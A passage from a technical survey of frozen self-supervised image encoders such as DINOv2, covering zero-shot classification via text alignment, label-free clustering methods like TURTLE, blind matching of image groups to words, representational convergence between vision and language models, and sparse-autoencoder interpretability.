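One likely reason is that a text encoder produces only roughly the right weights, and some features tolerate errors in the weights better than others. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and brightness, the ideal row has a weight of 1 on the cat-or-dog feature and 0 on brightness. If a text encoder gives brightness a weight of 0.01, and brightness has a standard deviation of 1,000, the error adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to a signal of ±1, and accuracy falls from 100% to about 54%. If brightness has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same error does no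 harm. A probe trained on a million labels can learn to avoid such errors, but a text encoder that has to cover the whole vocabulary is less likely to. MAE's features have strong components that don't reflect image content, such as patch position, and its low k-NN accuracy also suggests that the classes don't stand out.

MAE's large gap may also be partly due to which output the text encoder learned to match. In the DINOv2 run, that was the class token. If the MAE run used it too, some of the gap comes from using a token that was never trained to summarise the image. Training data is a less likely explanation, because I-JEPA and DINO also trained only on ImageNet's photographs. DINOv2 may have benefited from its much larger training set.

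Retrieving the right photograph for a caption was harder for all four encoders. On COCO, the correct photograph ranked first for 30.2% of captions with DINOv2 and 13.6% with MAE. A CLIP model that Jose and colleagues trained from scratch for the same number of steps scored lower than frozen DINOv2 on ImageNet classification (73.0%) but higher on retrieval (38.0%). DINOv2's frozen features were evidently good enough for identifying the main object, but some of what a full caption describes was either missing from them or hard to extract.

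### From 78.8% to 81.4%

The finished method, called dino.txt, adds several changes to the DINOv2 run. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Change | ImageNet zero-shot | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-image tuning on the class token | 78.8 | 30.2 |
| Use the average of the patch tokens as well | 79.2 | 34.7 |
| Double the batch to about 65,000 pairs | 79.8 | 35.1 |
| Train two extra transformer layers on top of the encoder | 79.7 | 42.1 |
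| Use a larger text encoder | 80.8 | 43.9 |
| Balance the training images by content as well as by caption | 81.4 | 45.4 |

The captions came from a pool of 2.3 billion image-caption pairs. At the larger batch size, 50,000 steps process about 3.2 billion pairs, counting repeats. So "zero-shot" here means replacing ImageNet's million or so labels with a much larger amount of general text. Web captions are easy to collect but noisy, and the pool includes captions such as "click to enlarge" and "Certified pre-owned 2018".

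The two extra layers are trained, so the final encoder isn't strictly frozen. These layers can compute new features from DINOv2's output. When Jose and colleagues added them, retrieval improved by 7 points, but ImageNet accuracy didn't improve. The text encoder could already use DINOv2's output unchanged for naming objects.

Keeping the main encoder frozen also saves computation. On 128 GPUs, dino.txt reached 81.4% in 19 hours, while CLIP training on the same pool took 110 hours to reach 79.0%. But freezing seems to limit the text encoder. On a benchmark of text-only tasks, dino.txt's text encoder scored 4.2% below CLIP's on average, and removing the two extra layers lowered its score by another 3.2%. The text encoder has to fit the distinctions present in the images, and some differences in meaning may not appear there.

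For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues used the same approach with a ViT-L encoder and reached 82.3% on ImageNet. DINOv3's probe score of 88.4% comes from the larger 7-billion-parameter model, so subtracting one score from the other would exaggerate the gap between zero-shot and probe accuracy.

Zero-shot classification with class names works better on ImageNet than on iNaturalist 2021, which has 10,000 species of plants and animals. On iNaturalist, dino.txt's zero-shot accuracy is 18.8%, while a linear probe on the largest DINOv2 gets 86.1%, according to Siméoni and colleagues. The probe used a bigger encoder, but that can't explain a 67-point gap. DINOv2's features separate the species very well, but the text encoder doesn't turn the species' names into weights that separate them. Captions rarely name a beetle's species, and training the image encoder on captions too doesn't solve this. The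 caption-trained models in the same comparison score between 5.7% and 17.6%.

The wording of class names matters even for common things. Jose and colleagues found that captions usually use "people" where a dataset has the class "person", and that a segmentation dataset's class "building" nearly always refers to a façade. They used the dataset's labelled regions to find the word closest to each class in the shared space. Replacing the official names with these words raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by 2.1 points without changing the image features.

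### Alignment probing

One can freeze both the image encoder and a language model and train only a linear layer on top of each, rather than train a whole text encoder. Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024) call this alignment probing in *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*, and train the two layers on 2.2 million captioned images. They test it on COCO by retrieving captions for images and images for captions, and measure how often the correct match is among the top ten.

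With a fixed language model, most of the image encoders scored between 50% and 75%. DINOv2 did best, and the MAE models did much worse than the rest. Across the encoders, retrieval performance correlated more strongly with k-NN accuracy on ImageNet (0.991) than with linear probe accuracy (0.847). Zhang and colleagues conclude that clustering quality matters more than linear separability for alignment with text.

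The number of encoders is small. They come from five training methods (iBOT, MAE, DINO, DINOv2 and AIM), some of them in several sizes, and models from the same method aren't independent evidence. MAE is also an outlier, as the appendix points out, with good linear probe accuracy and poor alignment. Two invented examples show how much one such encoder can do to a correlation:

- Five encoders have retrieval scores of 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75 and probe accuracies of 75, 77, 79, 81 and 83, which is a perfect correlation. Adding an encoder with a retrieval score of 20 and a probe accuracy of 77 lowers it to 0.60.
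- The same five encoders have k-NN accuracies of 76, 80, 78, 77 and 79, which correlate only weakly with retrieval, at 0.30. Adding an encoder with a retrieval score of 20 and a k-NN accuracy of 45 raises the correlation to 0.94.

The MAE models could therefore be responsible for most of the difference between 0.991 and 0.847. Among the other encoders, linear probing might predict alignment about as well as k-NN does, and recalculating both correlations without MAE would show whether it does. The results are still solid evidence that a good linear probe score doesn't guarantee good alignment, since MAE is a counterexample and had the same problem in the comparison by Jose and colleagues.

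Stretching the feature space changes the distances k-NN relies on, but not the accuracy of the best linear probe. It doesn't change the best possible alignment either, because alignment probing trains a linear layer on the image side that could undo the stretching. A plausible reason k-NN accuracy still predicts alignment is that 2.2 million noisy captions aren't enough to find the best layer. Features in which the categories already stand out need less correction, and k-NN accuracy measures how much they stand out.

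The details of alignment training matter as much as the choice of encoder. Zhang and colleagues aligned DINOv2 with a text encoder, keeping both frozen. With linear layers and the InfoNCE loss, they got 33.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They raised this to 54.0% by using non-linear layers, a different loss and extra machine-written captions for the same 2.2 million images. A low zero-shot score can therefore result from poor alignment training, so it is weak evidence that the image features lack information about the categories.

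The full method, SAIL, uses the improved recipe with more data. The results below are for DINOv2's ViT-L with two language models, GTE and the much larger NV-Embed-2.

| Captioned images | Zero-shot with GTE | Zero-shot with NV-Embed-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 million | 63.9 | 72.1 |
| 23 million | 65.4 | 73.4 |

Tripling the captioned images adds about 1.5 points, and switching to the better language model adds 8. The image features are the same across columns. NV-Embed-2 was trained on far more text than any caption collection contains, so it probably represents the differences between ImageNet's classes better, and the captions only have to connect these representations to the images.

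### Equal probe scores, unequal zero-shot scores

Public encoders differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. *LeVLJEPA* avoids this problem by comparing the three encoders from its background test, which learned from the same captioned images and differ only in the loss. One uses InfoNCE and another uses SigLIP's loss, both of which contrast true image-caption pairs with false ones. The third uses LeVLJEPA's predictive loss, which uses only true pairs, and a separate term that keeps the vectors spread out.

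The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds. The last two columns give accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. For VQAv2, a small trained network passed the encoder's patch tokens to a frozen language model.

| Loss | ImageNet probe | ImageNet zero-shot | Pets probe | Pets zero-shot | Questions, Llama-1B | Questions, Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
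| SigLIP | 66.34 | 50.78 | 82.64 | 77.27 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| InfoNCE | 65.75 | 47.32 | 82.86 | 68.98 | 51.6 | 49.4 |
| LeVLJEPA | 65.42 | 42.45 | 81.28 | 59.63 | 54.2 | 54.1 |

The ImageNet probe scores are within a point of one another, while the zero-shot scores differ by more than 8 points. On pets, the probe scores differ by less than 2 points and the zero-shot scores by almost 18. The image features separate the classes about equally well in all three encoders, so most of the zero-shot difference must come from how well the class names match the image features of their classes. *LeVLJEPA* attributes this to the training objective. Zero-shot classification requires telling a matching name from non-matching ones, and the two contrastive losses train this ability.

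The difference also depends on scale. With 12 million training images and smaller batches, all three methods reached 12.4% to 14.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and about 31.9% probe accuracy. *LeVLJEPA* suggests that contrastive losses need large batches to provide enough false pairs. The two experiments also used different datasets, so batch size may not be the only reason. Absolute zero-shot scores would probably be higher with better prompts, since every test used a single phrase for each class name.

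The encoders' zero-shot ranking reverses when they supply images to a language model, and this happens with both Llama and Qwen. The differences between encoders on these questions are fairly large compared with what the encoder contributes overall, since an untrained encoder already gets 43.2% with Llama and 43.6% with Qwen. LeVLJEPA also comes first on two other question sets, though some of the differences are within the variation between runs.

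*LeVLJEPA* describes zero-shot accuracy as inversely related to an encoder's value to a language model. With three encoders, the two rankings would be exactly reversed by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence for a general inverse relationship. The tests also use different outputs of the encoder. Zero-shot classification uses one vector for the whole image, while the language model receives all 196 patch tokens. The contrastive losses train only the single vector directly, which may be why their encoders do worse with the language model. LeVLJEPA's encoder also scored at least 2 points higher when a linear layer labeled each patch of an image.

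An encoder's zero-shot score can be a misleading measure of its features, even when it was trained with captions. In this group, SigLIP is the best choice for classifying images by name and LeVLJEPA is the best choice for a system that answers questions about images, although their linear probe scores are close.

### How many photographs a class name is worth

The zero-shot classifier and the probe can also be combined, which gives a way of measuring how much a class name contributes. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, assume that the photographs of class c are scattered around an unknown centre m_c with variance σ² in every direction. They treat the class name's vector t_c as another noisy estimate of the same centre, with variance τ². The best estimate from n labelled photographs with mean x̄_c, together with the name, weights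 each source by the inverse of its variance:

m̂_c = (n · x̄_c + κ · t_c) / (n + κ), where κ = σ²/τ²

The name therefore counts as much as κ labelled photographs. With n = 0, the estimate is just the name's vector, which gives the zero-shot classifier. As n grows, the classifier comes to depend almost entirely on the labelled photographs.

Bensaid and colleagues then tried different values of κ on real encoders and kept the one with the best accuracy on validation images. The best κ was 4 for CLIP and SigLIP and 8 for PE-Core, a more recent caption-trained encoder. It was 1 for DINOv2 with a small text module trained on 12 million captions. Because κ is a ratio, a low value can mean that the class name is a poor guide to the photographs or that the photographs of a class are tightly clustered. For DINOv2, the names seem to be a poor guide, because using them alone was more than 20 points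 worse than using only the photographs. Its text module learned from far fewer captions than dino.txt did, so a better-aligned text encoder would probably raise κ.

The model simplifies by assuming the same spread in every direction and for every class. An average κ also hides large differences between names. The name "golden retriever" probably helps as much as many photographs would, while the name of an obscure beetle may not help at all.

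The following accuracies are averages over 11 datasets, including ImageNet and sets of aircraft, flower and satellite images. Both encoders are ViT-B/16. DINOv3's classifier is a linear probe trained only on the labelled photographs, while PE-Core's classifier also uses the class names.

| Labelled photographs per class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, no text | – | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
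| PE-Core with class names | 79.7 | 82.7 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 88.0 |

With one labelled photograph per class, DINOv3 is 20.7 points less accurate than PE-Core is with class names alone, but with eight it is more accurate. So if someone can label between four and eight photographs per class, an image-only encoder is about as useful as a caption-trained one used without labels. Labelling that many may be impractical when there are thousands of classes or when nobody has listed the classes in advance, and text then has a clear advantage.

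### Whether captions reveal meaning or supply it

A result such as DINOv2's 78.8% could mean that the encoder had already learned the category "collie" and the captions only attached the word. It could also mean that the system learned the category from the captions, using the encoder's features as little more than raw input.

The first reading is right about the distinctions between classes. A zero-shot classifier on frozen features is a linear classifier, so it can't be more accurate than the best linear classifier on the same features. If collies and other sheepdogs weren't linearly separable in DINOv2's output, no caption could make them separable by a zero-shot classifier. A comparison of encoders also supports this reading. Jose and colleagues gave MAE and DINOv2 the same kind of captions and the same number of training steps, so the captions can't explain the 26.5-point difference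 in their results.

But a frozen encoder can separate images in many more ways than people have names for. Its features may separate collies from other dogs, dogs facing left from dogs facing right, and sharp photographs from blurred ones. Captions determine which of these distinctions get names and where the boundaries between categories fall. A caption that mentions a collie works as a noisy label for the photograph, so training on billions of captions is a form of supervision even though nobody wrote them for ImageNet. The species results show how much zero-shot classification depends on this supervision, since DINOv2's features separate the species well but the species names are of little use where captions rarely mention them.

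Both readings are therefore partly right, and how much each contributes varies with the class. To measure this for collies, one could remove every caption that mentions them, by that name or a synonym, and repeat the training. If the text encoder still produced good weights for "collie", those weights must have come from related words. If accuracy on collies collapsed instead, the removed captions had served as labels. Aligning the same captions with an untrained image encoder would show how much accuracy captions can produce without any learned image features.

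The DINOv3 result with printed words makes the question harder, because that encoder already had some connection between words and objects before any caption training. Gjølbye and colleagues then fine-tuned it and nine other encoders on captioned photographs that contained no visible text. Afterwards, they printed words on four backgrounds each and checked whether a word's synonym was among its ten nearest neighbours. In DINOv3-H, the share of words that passed rose from about 2% to 11%, while the other encoders changed very little. If captions were teaching word meanings from scratch, one might expect the other encoders to improve too, so the result favours the idea that captions brought out something DINOv3-H had already learned. But DINOv3-H may just be better at learning new word meanings because it could already read the words, and the experiment can't rule this out.

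## What can be recovered without labels or captions

A linear probe learns the boundaries between classes from labels, and a zero-shot classifier gets them from captions. If self-supervised training had already grouped images into the categories people use, a clustering algorithm could separate collies from tigers using only the features of unlabelled photographs. Clustering therefore tests the strictest reading of the claim that features are "semantic".

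### Scoring groups that have no names

A clustering algorithm returns numbered groups, so someone has to match each group to a class before measuring accuracy. Suppose k-means splits 100 cats and 100 dogs into two groups. Group 1 contains 80 cats and 60 dogs, and group 2 contains 20 cats and 40 dogs. If group 1 is matched to cats and group 2 to dogs, 120 of the 200 images are correct, or 60%. The opposite matching gives 40%. Gwilliam and Shrivastava use Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing of groups and classes with the highest accuracy, so the score here is 60%. With two classes, the score can't fall below 50%, because one of the two pairings is always correct for at least half the images.

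Matching the groups to classes requires labels, but little information from them. Specifying one of the possible pairings of 1,000 groups with 1,000 classes takes about 8,500 bits, whereas the labels used to train an ImageNet probe contain up to 12.8 million bits.

On ImageNet, k-means accuracy was between 26% and 38% with the six self-supervised encoders that Gwilliam and Shrivastava compared, and 58.9% with an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels. k-NN classification on the same self-supervised features was 20 to 32 points more accurate than k-means, so an image's nearest neighbours often belong to its class even when the class doesn't form a separate cluster. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, however, the self-supervised encoder Barlow Twins reached 63.7% and the supervised one 55.0%.

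One-to-one matching is awkward when an algorithm finds more or fewer groups than there are classes. Mutual information avoids the pairing, because it only measures how many bits an image's group reveals about its class. But it rewards splitting. If every image has its own group, the group reveals the class completely. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) corrects for this:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

Here I is the mutual information between groups and classes, E is the average of I when images are assigned at random to groups of the same sizes, and H is the average of the groups' entropy and the classes' entropy. Groups that match the classes exactly score 100%, and random groups score about 0. Putting each image in its own group also scores 0, because any random assignment to groups of that size has the same mutual information with the classes.

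### Clustering 26 unfamiliar datasets

*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum et al., 2024) used AMI to test whether features form meaningful groups on data that the encoder never trained on. The study compared self-supervised encoders, trained on ImageNet's photographs alone with MoCo-v3, DINO, VICReg or MAE, with encoders trained on ImageNet's labels. It left out DINOv2 because that model's much larger training set overlaps with the usual test datasets.

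Lowe and colleagues ran six versions of standard clustering algorithms on each of 26 datasets. Three versions received the true number of classes, and three had to infer it. The team chose the algorithms' settings using labelled ImageNet images and then kept them fixed, so the settings also relied on some label information.

The table gives average differences in AMI, in percentage points. It leaves out MAE, which did much worse than the others.

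| Test images | Self-supervised minus supervised | Effect of fine-tuning the self-supervised encoders on ImageNet's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Similar photographs and classes to ImageNet's | −9.8 | +11.1 |
| ImageNet's classes, but as sketches, art or on other backgrounds | −7.5 | +8.1 |
| Similar photographs, new classes | −10.7 | +11.0 |
| Fine distinctions, such as species or aircraft models | no clear difference | no clear change |
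| Very different images, such as tumour tissue or satellite pictures | +4.1 | −5.8 |

The supervised encoders' advantage near ImageNet is unsurprising, since their training pulled images of the same class together. The last row shows that on data far from ImageNet, the self-supervised features formed groups that matched human labels slightly better, and fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels removed this advantage. Training on one set of categories evidently made some other categories harder to find.

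Knowing the number of classes in advance made little difference. Two of the three versions that had to infer it did about as well as k-means, which received it as an input. Untrained networks and raw pixels gave negligible scores, so training produced nearly all of the structure.

MAE's features cluster poorly, even though a linear probe on them can tell 1,000 classes apart with about 68% accuracy. On ImageNet-9's nine broad classes, clustering MAE's features gave an AMI of only 38% to 44%, depending on which of the model's outputs was used, while DINO's features gave 72% with the same architecture. The differences that the probe relies on are too small a part of MAE's features to determine the clusters.

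Fine categories are harder to recover with every encoder. On iNaturalist 2021, Lowe and colleagues measured how much of the labels' information the clusters explained, again corrected for chance. The share was high for kingdoms and phyla, but at most 10% for species. The test is hard, with only ten photographs for each of 10,000 species. Even so, clustering these features to discover species would mostly produce broader groups.

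### Labels pick one grouping among many

The same study includes a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, in which each image is labelled with the digit at its centre. Lowe and colleagues found that the groups matched the digits' colour and font more closely than their values. Someone cataloguing house signs might prefer that grouping. It scores poorly on AMI only because the dataset's creators chose to label digits.

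Knowing the number of classes isn't enough to determine which grouping is right. Suppose a collection contains ten digits in ten fonts, with every combination equally common. Sorting by digit gives ten equal groups, and so does sorting by font. An algorithm that sorts perfectly by font reveals nothing about the digits, so its AMI with the digit labels is 0. Clustering into 100 groups could separate every combination of digit and font. A person could then label one image from each group and merge the groups by digit, which takes 100 labels however many images there are. This would save a lot of labelling, but the person would still decide what the categories are.

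Backgrounds raise the same problem. When ImageNet-9's objects appear on random backgrounds, AMI falls from 70% to 43% for a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, and from 69% to 60% for a supervised one. Grouping photographs partly by setting is reasonable when no labels specify that the object matters most. AMI fell less for DINO's vision transformer, from 72% to 61%. Lowe and colleagues suggest that its attention mechanism learned to concentrate on the main object, which a ResNet can't do.

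Some measures of clustering quality need no labels at all. The silhouette score of an image is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other images in its group and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. Lowe and colleagues found that groupings with high silhouette scores usually had high AMI too, especially after a method called UMAP had reduced the features to fewer dimensions. That makes the silhouette score useful for guessing whether clustering will work on a new dataset. It is much less useful for choosing between two groupings of the same images, because it measures how compact the groups are. If fonts form tighter groups than digits, the font grouping will score higher.

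### Searching for an easy labelling

TURTLE, the method by Gadetsky and colleagues, starts from the observation that linear classifiers on good features do well on most tasks that people have labelled. It reverses this and searches for the labelling that a linear classifier would find easiest:

1. Compute the features φ(x) of every image with a frozen encoder, and set the number of classes.
2. Give each image provisional class probabilities, τ(x) = softmax(θᵀφ(x)), where θ is a table of adjustable weights.
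3. Train an ordinary linear classifier on these provisional labels as if they were real.
4. Adjust θ so that the classifier's loss on the provisional labels goes down.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally put each image in its most probable class.

The easiest labelling of all puts every image in the same class. To rule this out, TURTLE minimises

(the classifier's total loss) − γ · H(average of τ(x) over all images)

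where H is entropy and γ is usually 10. The entropy is highest when all classes are equally common, so the second term pushes the search towards groups of similar size. This suits most benchmarks, but it could be a handicap for someone looking for a rare disease in a collection of scans.

When TURTLE uses two encoders, it trains a separate classifier on each one's features and adds up the losses, so a labelling has to be easy to learn in both feature spaces.

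For two classes, Gadetsky and colleagues argue that the search favours labellings with a wide margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest image. If four images have a single feature with values −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, a boundary at 0 has a margin of 0.9, while a boundary at −1, which separates the first image from the rest, has a margin of 0.1. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, and a wider margin allows a lower loss after the same number of training steps. Gadetsky and colleagues describe their proof as rather informal, since it assumes that training has run for a very long time.

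Searching for wide margins can give a different answer from k-means. In the earlier example, cats and dogs differ by 2 units on one feature, and brightness has a standard deviation of 1,000 on the other. k-means separates bright images from dark ones however many images there are. With 100 images, a search for the widest margin would probably do the same, because neighbouring brightness values in the middle of the range are about 25 units apart. With 100,000 images, those gaps shrink to about 0.025 units, while the gap between cats and dogs stays at 2. Among groupings of roughly equal size, the widest margin would then be between cats and dogs. Many everyday categories may have a similar gap between them, since few things are halfway between a cat and a dog.

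### How close TURTLE comes to a probe

TURTLE reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet under one-to-one matching, 5.5 points above the previous best result without labels. It used features from CLIP and DINOv2 together, and the search took less than five minutes once those features were computed.

Gadetsky and colleagues also ran TURTLE on 26 datasets with CLIP's features alone. On average, TURTLE matched CLIP's zero-shot classifier, and it was more accurate on 13 of the datasets. Both are linear classifiers on the same features, but only the zero-shot classifier used the class names.

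Across the 26 datasets, TURTLE's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with that of a linear probe on these CLIP features. On five datasets, TURTLE's accuracy was within 3 points of the probe's. Two of the five contain everyday objects, and the others contain flowers, food and hateful memes. These results are the strongest evidence that a high probe score can predict high accuracy without labels.

This correlation is weaker evidence about choosing an encoder, because it compares easy datasets with hard ones for a single encoder. A dataset of ten very different objects will be easy for almost any method. A more relevant experiment is the one Gadetsky and colleagues ran on ImageNet, using TURTLE with seven different feature spaces, alone and in pairs. They found a correlation of 0.74 between TURTLE's accuracy and feature quality, as measured by a linear probe. The pairs share encoders, so the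 results are not independent, but better probe scores did tend to go with better label-free classification.

TURTLE's result on the memes may be less impressive than its result on the flowers. The memes have only two classes, so matching guarantees at least 50% accuracy, and TURTLE may be close to the probe there because both do badly. On the other 21 datasets, the gap between TURTLE and the probe was more than 3 points.

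TURTLE itself needs no labels or captions, but CLIP was trained on captions, which may have arranged its features around the things people name. The 0.87 correlation and the five near-matches use only CLIP's features, and the 72.9% uses them alongside DINOv2's. These results therefore don't show how well TURTLE would do on features learned from images alone.

Class names still help a lot on some tasks. With a smaller CLIP encoder and DINOv2, TURTLE was 99.7% accurate on flowers and 95.5% on satellite images, but only 32.6% on car models. Methods that used the class names reached 57% to 62% on car models with the smaller CLIP encoder alone. Photographs of cars can also be grouped by colour, body shape or viewing angle, and TURTLE may have used a mixture of these.

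Benchmarks contain human choices that make label-free methods look better. Someone assembled the flower dataset to illustrate 102 kinds of flower, so the kind of flower is one of the main ways its images differ. A folder of holiday photographs was not assembled around categories, and it is much less clear which grouping a person would want.

### Naming groups without captions

Even a perfect grouping gives the groups only numbers, not names. Naming them normally takes labels or a text encoder trained on captions. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match groups to words without either, by comparing distances between images with distances between words. Cats resemble dogs more than aeroplanes in photographs, and the word "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "aeroplane" in a language model trained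 only on text. If such relations agree well enough, they could show which word belongs to each group.

Suppose there are three groups of images, A, B and C. The distance from A to B is 2, from A to C is 9, and from B to C is 8. Among the words, the distance from "cat" to "dog" is 3, from "cat" to "aeroplane" is 9, and from "dog" to "aeroplane" is 7. For each way of assigning the names, one can add up the squared differences between the image distances and the word distances:

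| A | B | C | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | aeroplane | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| dog | cat | aeroplane | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |
| aeroplane | dog | cat | 25 + 0 + 25 = 50 |

The other three assignments have mismatches of 62 to 86. The aeroplanes are easy to identify, but small errors in the distances could swap the cats and dogs.

In general, the task is to find the assignment π that minimises

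Σ ℓ(X_ij, Y_π(i)π(j)), summed over all pairs of groups i and j

where X holds the distances between groups of images, Y holds the distances between words, and ℓ measures how much two distances differ. This is a quadratic assignment problem, and no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Ten names already allow 3.6 million assignments. An approximate answer is often useless. In a test with ten classes, three faster methods that rarely or never found the best assignment named only 19% to 38% of the classes correctly, while the method that Schnaus and colleagues developed found the best assignment every time and named all ten.

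The first experiments represented each class by the average features of a random subset of its photographs. Labels were therefore used to group the photographs, but not to match the groups to names. DINOv2 did best, with up to 80% of the names correct on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes where guessing would get 10%, and 100% on larger photographs of the same classes.

They then replaced the class averages with the centres of k-means clusters, so the grouping no longer used labels either. With DINOv2, this classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10's images correctly using one text encoder and 37.3% using another. CLIP's image features reached only about 29% with either. All of these results are well above guessing, and except in CLIP's case, the vision side used no labelled or captioned images. The user still has to supply the right ten names, and the choice of text encoder makes a large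 difference that someone without labels couldn't measure directly.

Matching worked on larger sets of classes only when Schnaus and colleagues selected, from 100 classes, subsets whose image distances agreed best with their word distances under the correct names. Matching was highly accurate for many selected subsets of fewer than 40 classes. This selection requires knowing the correct names in advance, so the results show that some sets of classes have similar relations in images and text, but not that the method could name an arbitrary set. The method's running time also grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so going from 10 classes to 1,000 would take about ten billion times as long.

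### Whether vision and language models converge

Blind matching works only if image and text models arrange things in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks improve, their representations converge towards a shared model of reality, whatever kind of data they train on. They called this the "platonic representation hypothesis". If it were true in detail, captions would matter much less for connecting an encoder to words.

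The main evidence uses mutual nearest neighbours. For each image in a captioned collection, a vision model finds the k closest images, and a language model finds the k captions closest to that image's caption. The score is the share of these neighbours that belong to the same image-caption pairs. The captions serve only to check the agreement, and neither model trains on the pairs.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and k = 10. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 in this setting for DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, so on average fewer than 1.4 of the ten neighbours matched. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million images, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, didn't show this drop.

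In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, and it will be the closest match in both models. In a larger collection with better matches, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between the models' nearest neighbors stays stable if the number of neighbors compared is kept at about 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore agree on broad categories but disagree about which items within a category are most similar.

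Koepke and colleagues also reported that one of the hypothesis's predictions, that better language models agree more with vision models, held only weakly for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) later re-examined this prediction by comparing 21 language models with DINOv3, and found partial support for it. On the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its overlap with DINOv3 was 0.46. On detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. How well a caption describes the picture seems to matter more here than its length.

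Better captions also raised the overlap. The best pair of layers reached 0.143 on Wikipedia, and scores on two sets of human-written captions were above 0.3. Two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. These results come from samples of 1,024 images and ten neighbours, so they don't answer the objection that agreement disappears at a finer scale.

Image features can overlap with text features and still not be enough to classify images from class names. DINOv2 and DINOv3 agreed more with separately trained text models than CLIP's image encoder did with its own text encoder, but of the three, only CLIP can classify images directly from class names.

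The evidence supports a modest form of convergence, enough to match a few very different classes but probably not to name similar ones. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Yoon, Yue and Kim, 2025) found the same limit with other similarity measures, which easily distinguished correct captions from unrelated ones but barely distinguished them from captions with one wrong detail.

### Looking for separate properties

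Clustering puts each photograph in one group, although a picture of a striped bird on a branch has many properties at once. A sparse autoencoder looks for such properties separately. It is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild an encoder's feature vector x from a list of numbers z that are mostly zero:

z = σ(W_enc (x − b)), and then x ≈ W_dec z + b

In the common TopK version, σ keeps only the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Each entry, called a unit, contributes one fixed direction to the reconstruction. Researchers hope that when only a few units are active for each image, every unit will stand for something recognisable, such as stripes.

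In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoder units for DINOv2 and CLIP match concepts that people had labelled. They used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each concept, they searched for up to three units that together were active on the images containing it. An autoencoder with thousands of units will contain some good matches by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

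On DINOv2's features, trained autoencoder units generally matched the attributes better than untrained ones. But single units matched the bird attributes poorly at every autoencoder size, and combinations of units did clearly better, so the features may contain an attribute that no single unit represents. With CLIP, even the combinations performed well below linear probes trained on the same attributes.

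A unit that matches "boat" might be responding to water, just as a probe might. Klotz and colleagues tested for this with an image generator that changed one thing in a photograph, such as giving a bird a spotted breast instead of a plain one. After checks by a classifier and by people, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes with one kind of object removed. A unit should switch on when its attribute or object is added and off when it is removed. In tests on CLIP, trained units responded in the right direction, while untrained ones scored close to zero. With some types of autoencoder, adding units improved the match with the labels but weakened the response to the edits, so a good match isn't enough to show that a unit has the right meaning.

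Some units in the study's examples only roughly match their names. The images that most strongly activated the "sports ball" unit were all of tennis, including one with no visible ball. Units for "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a 2025 study of 32,000 units in DINOv2, found that classification used some units that were active everywhere in an image except on the object being classified.

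Klotz and colleagues used labels only to check the units. Someone without labels would need another way to name them. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, automated this with a language model. It received written descriptions of small squares from images that strongly activated a unit, proposed what the unit stood for, and predicted the unit's activity on squares from other images. For autoencoders on DINOv2, the average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.06 to 0.43, although the autoencoders reproduced more than 91% of the variance in the features. Some units may be more meaningful than these correlations suggest, because the descriptions covered only texture, shape and colour in each square and could easily miss what a unit responded to.

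Other units have a clear meaning that no class label covers. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes units specific to DINOv2 that respond to edges converging towards a vanishing point, and others that respond to the tilt of the picture.

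## Using frozen features directly for matching, surprise and planning

Features can be useful without class names because a program can compare feature vectors. It can find the same part on two different objects by comparing the features of patches from two photographs. It can measure surprise, meaning how unexpected the next frames of a video are, by comparing their features with those a model predicted. A robot can choose its actions by comparing predicted features with those of a picture of its goal.

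| Use | Frozen | Trained for the task | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | encoder | nothing | a marked point in one photograph |
| Surprise | encoder and feature predictor | nothing | pairs of videos that differ in one event |
| Planning | encoder | a model of how actions change the features | recordings of actions, and a goal image |

### Matching parts of objects

Suppose someone marks the front left wheel of a car in one photograph and wants to find the same wheel on a different car. This task is called semantic correspondence. A frozen encoder turns both photographs into patch tokens. If x is the token at the marked point and y_j is the token of patch j in the second photograph, the match is

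the patch j with the highest cos(x, y_j)

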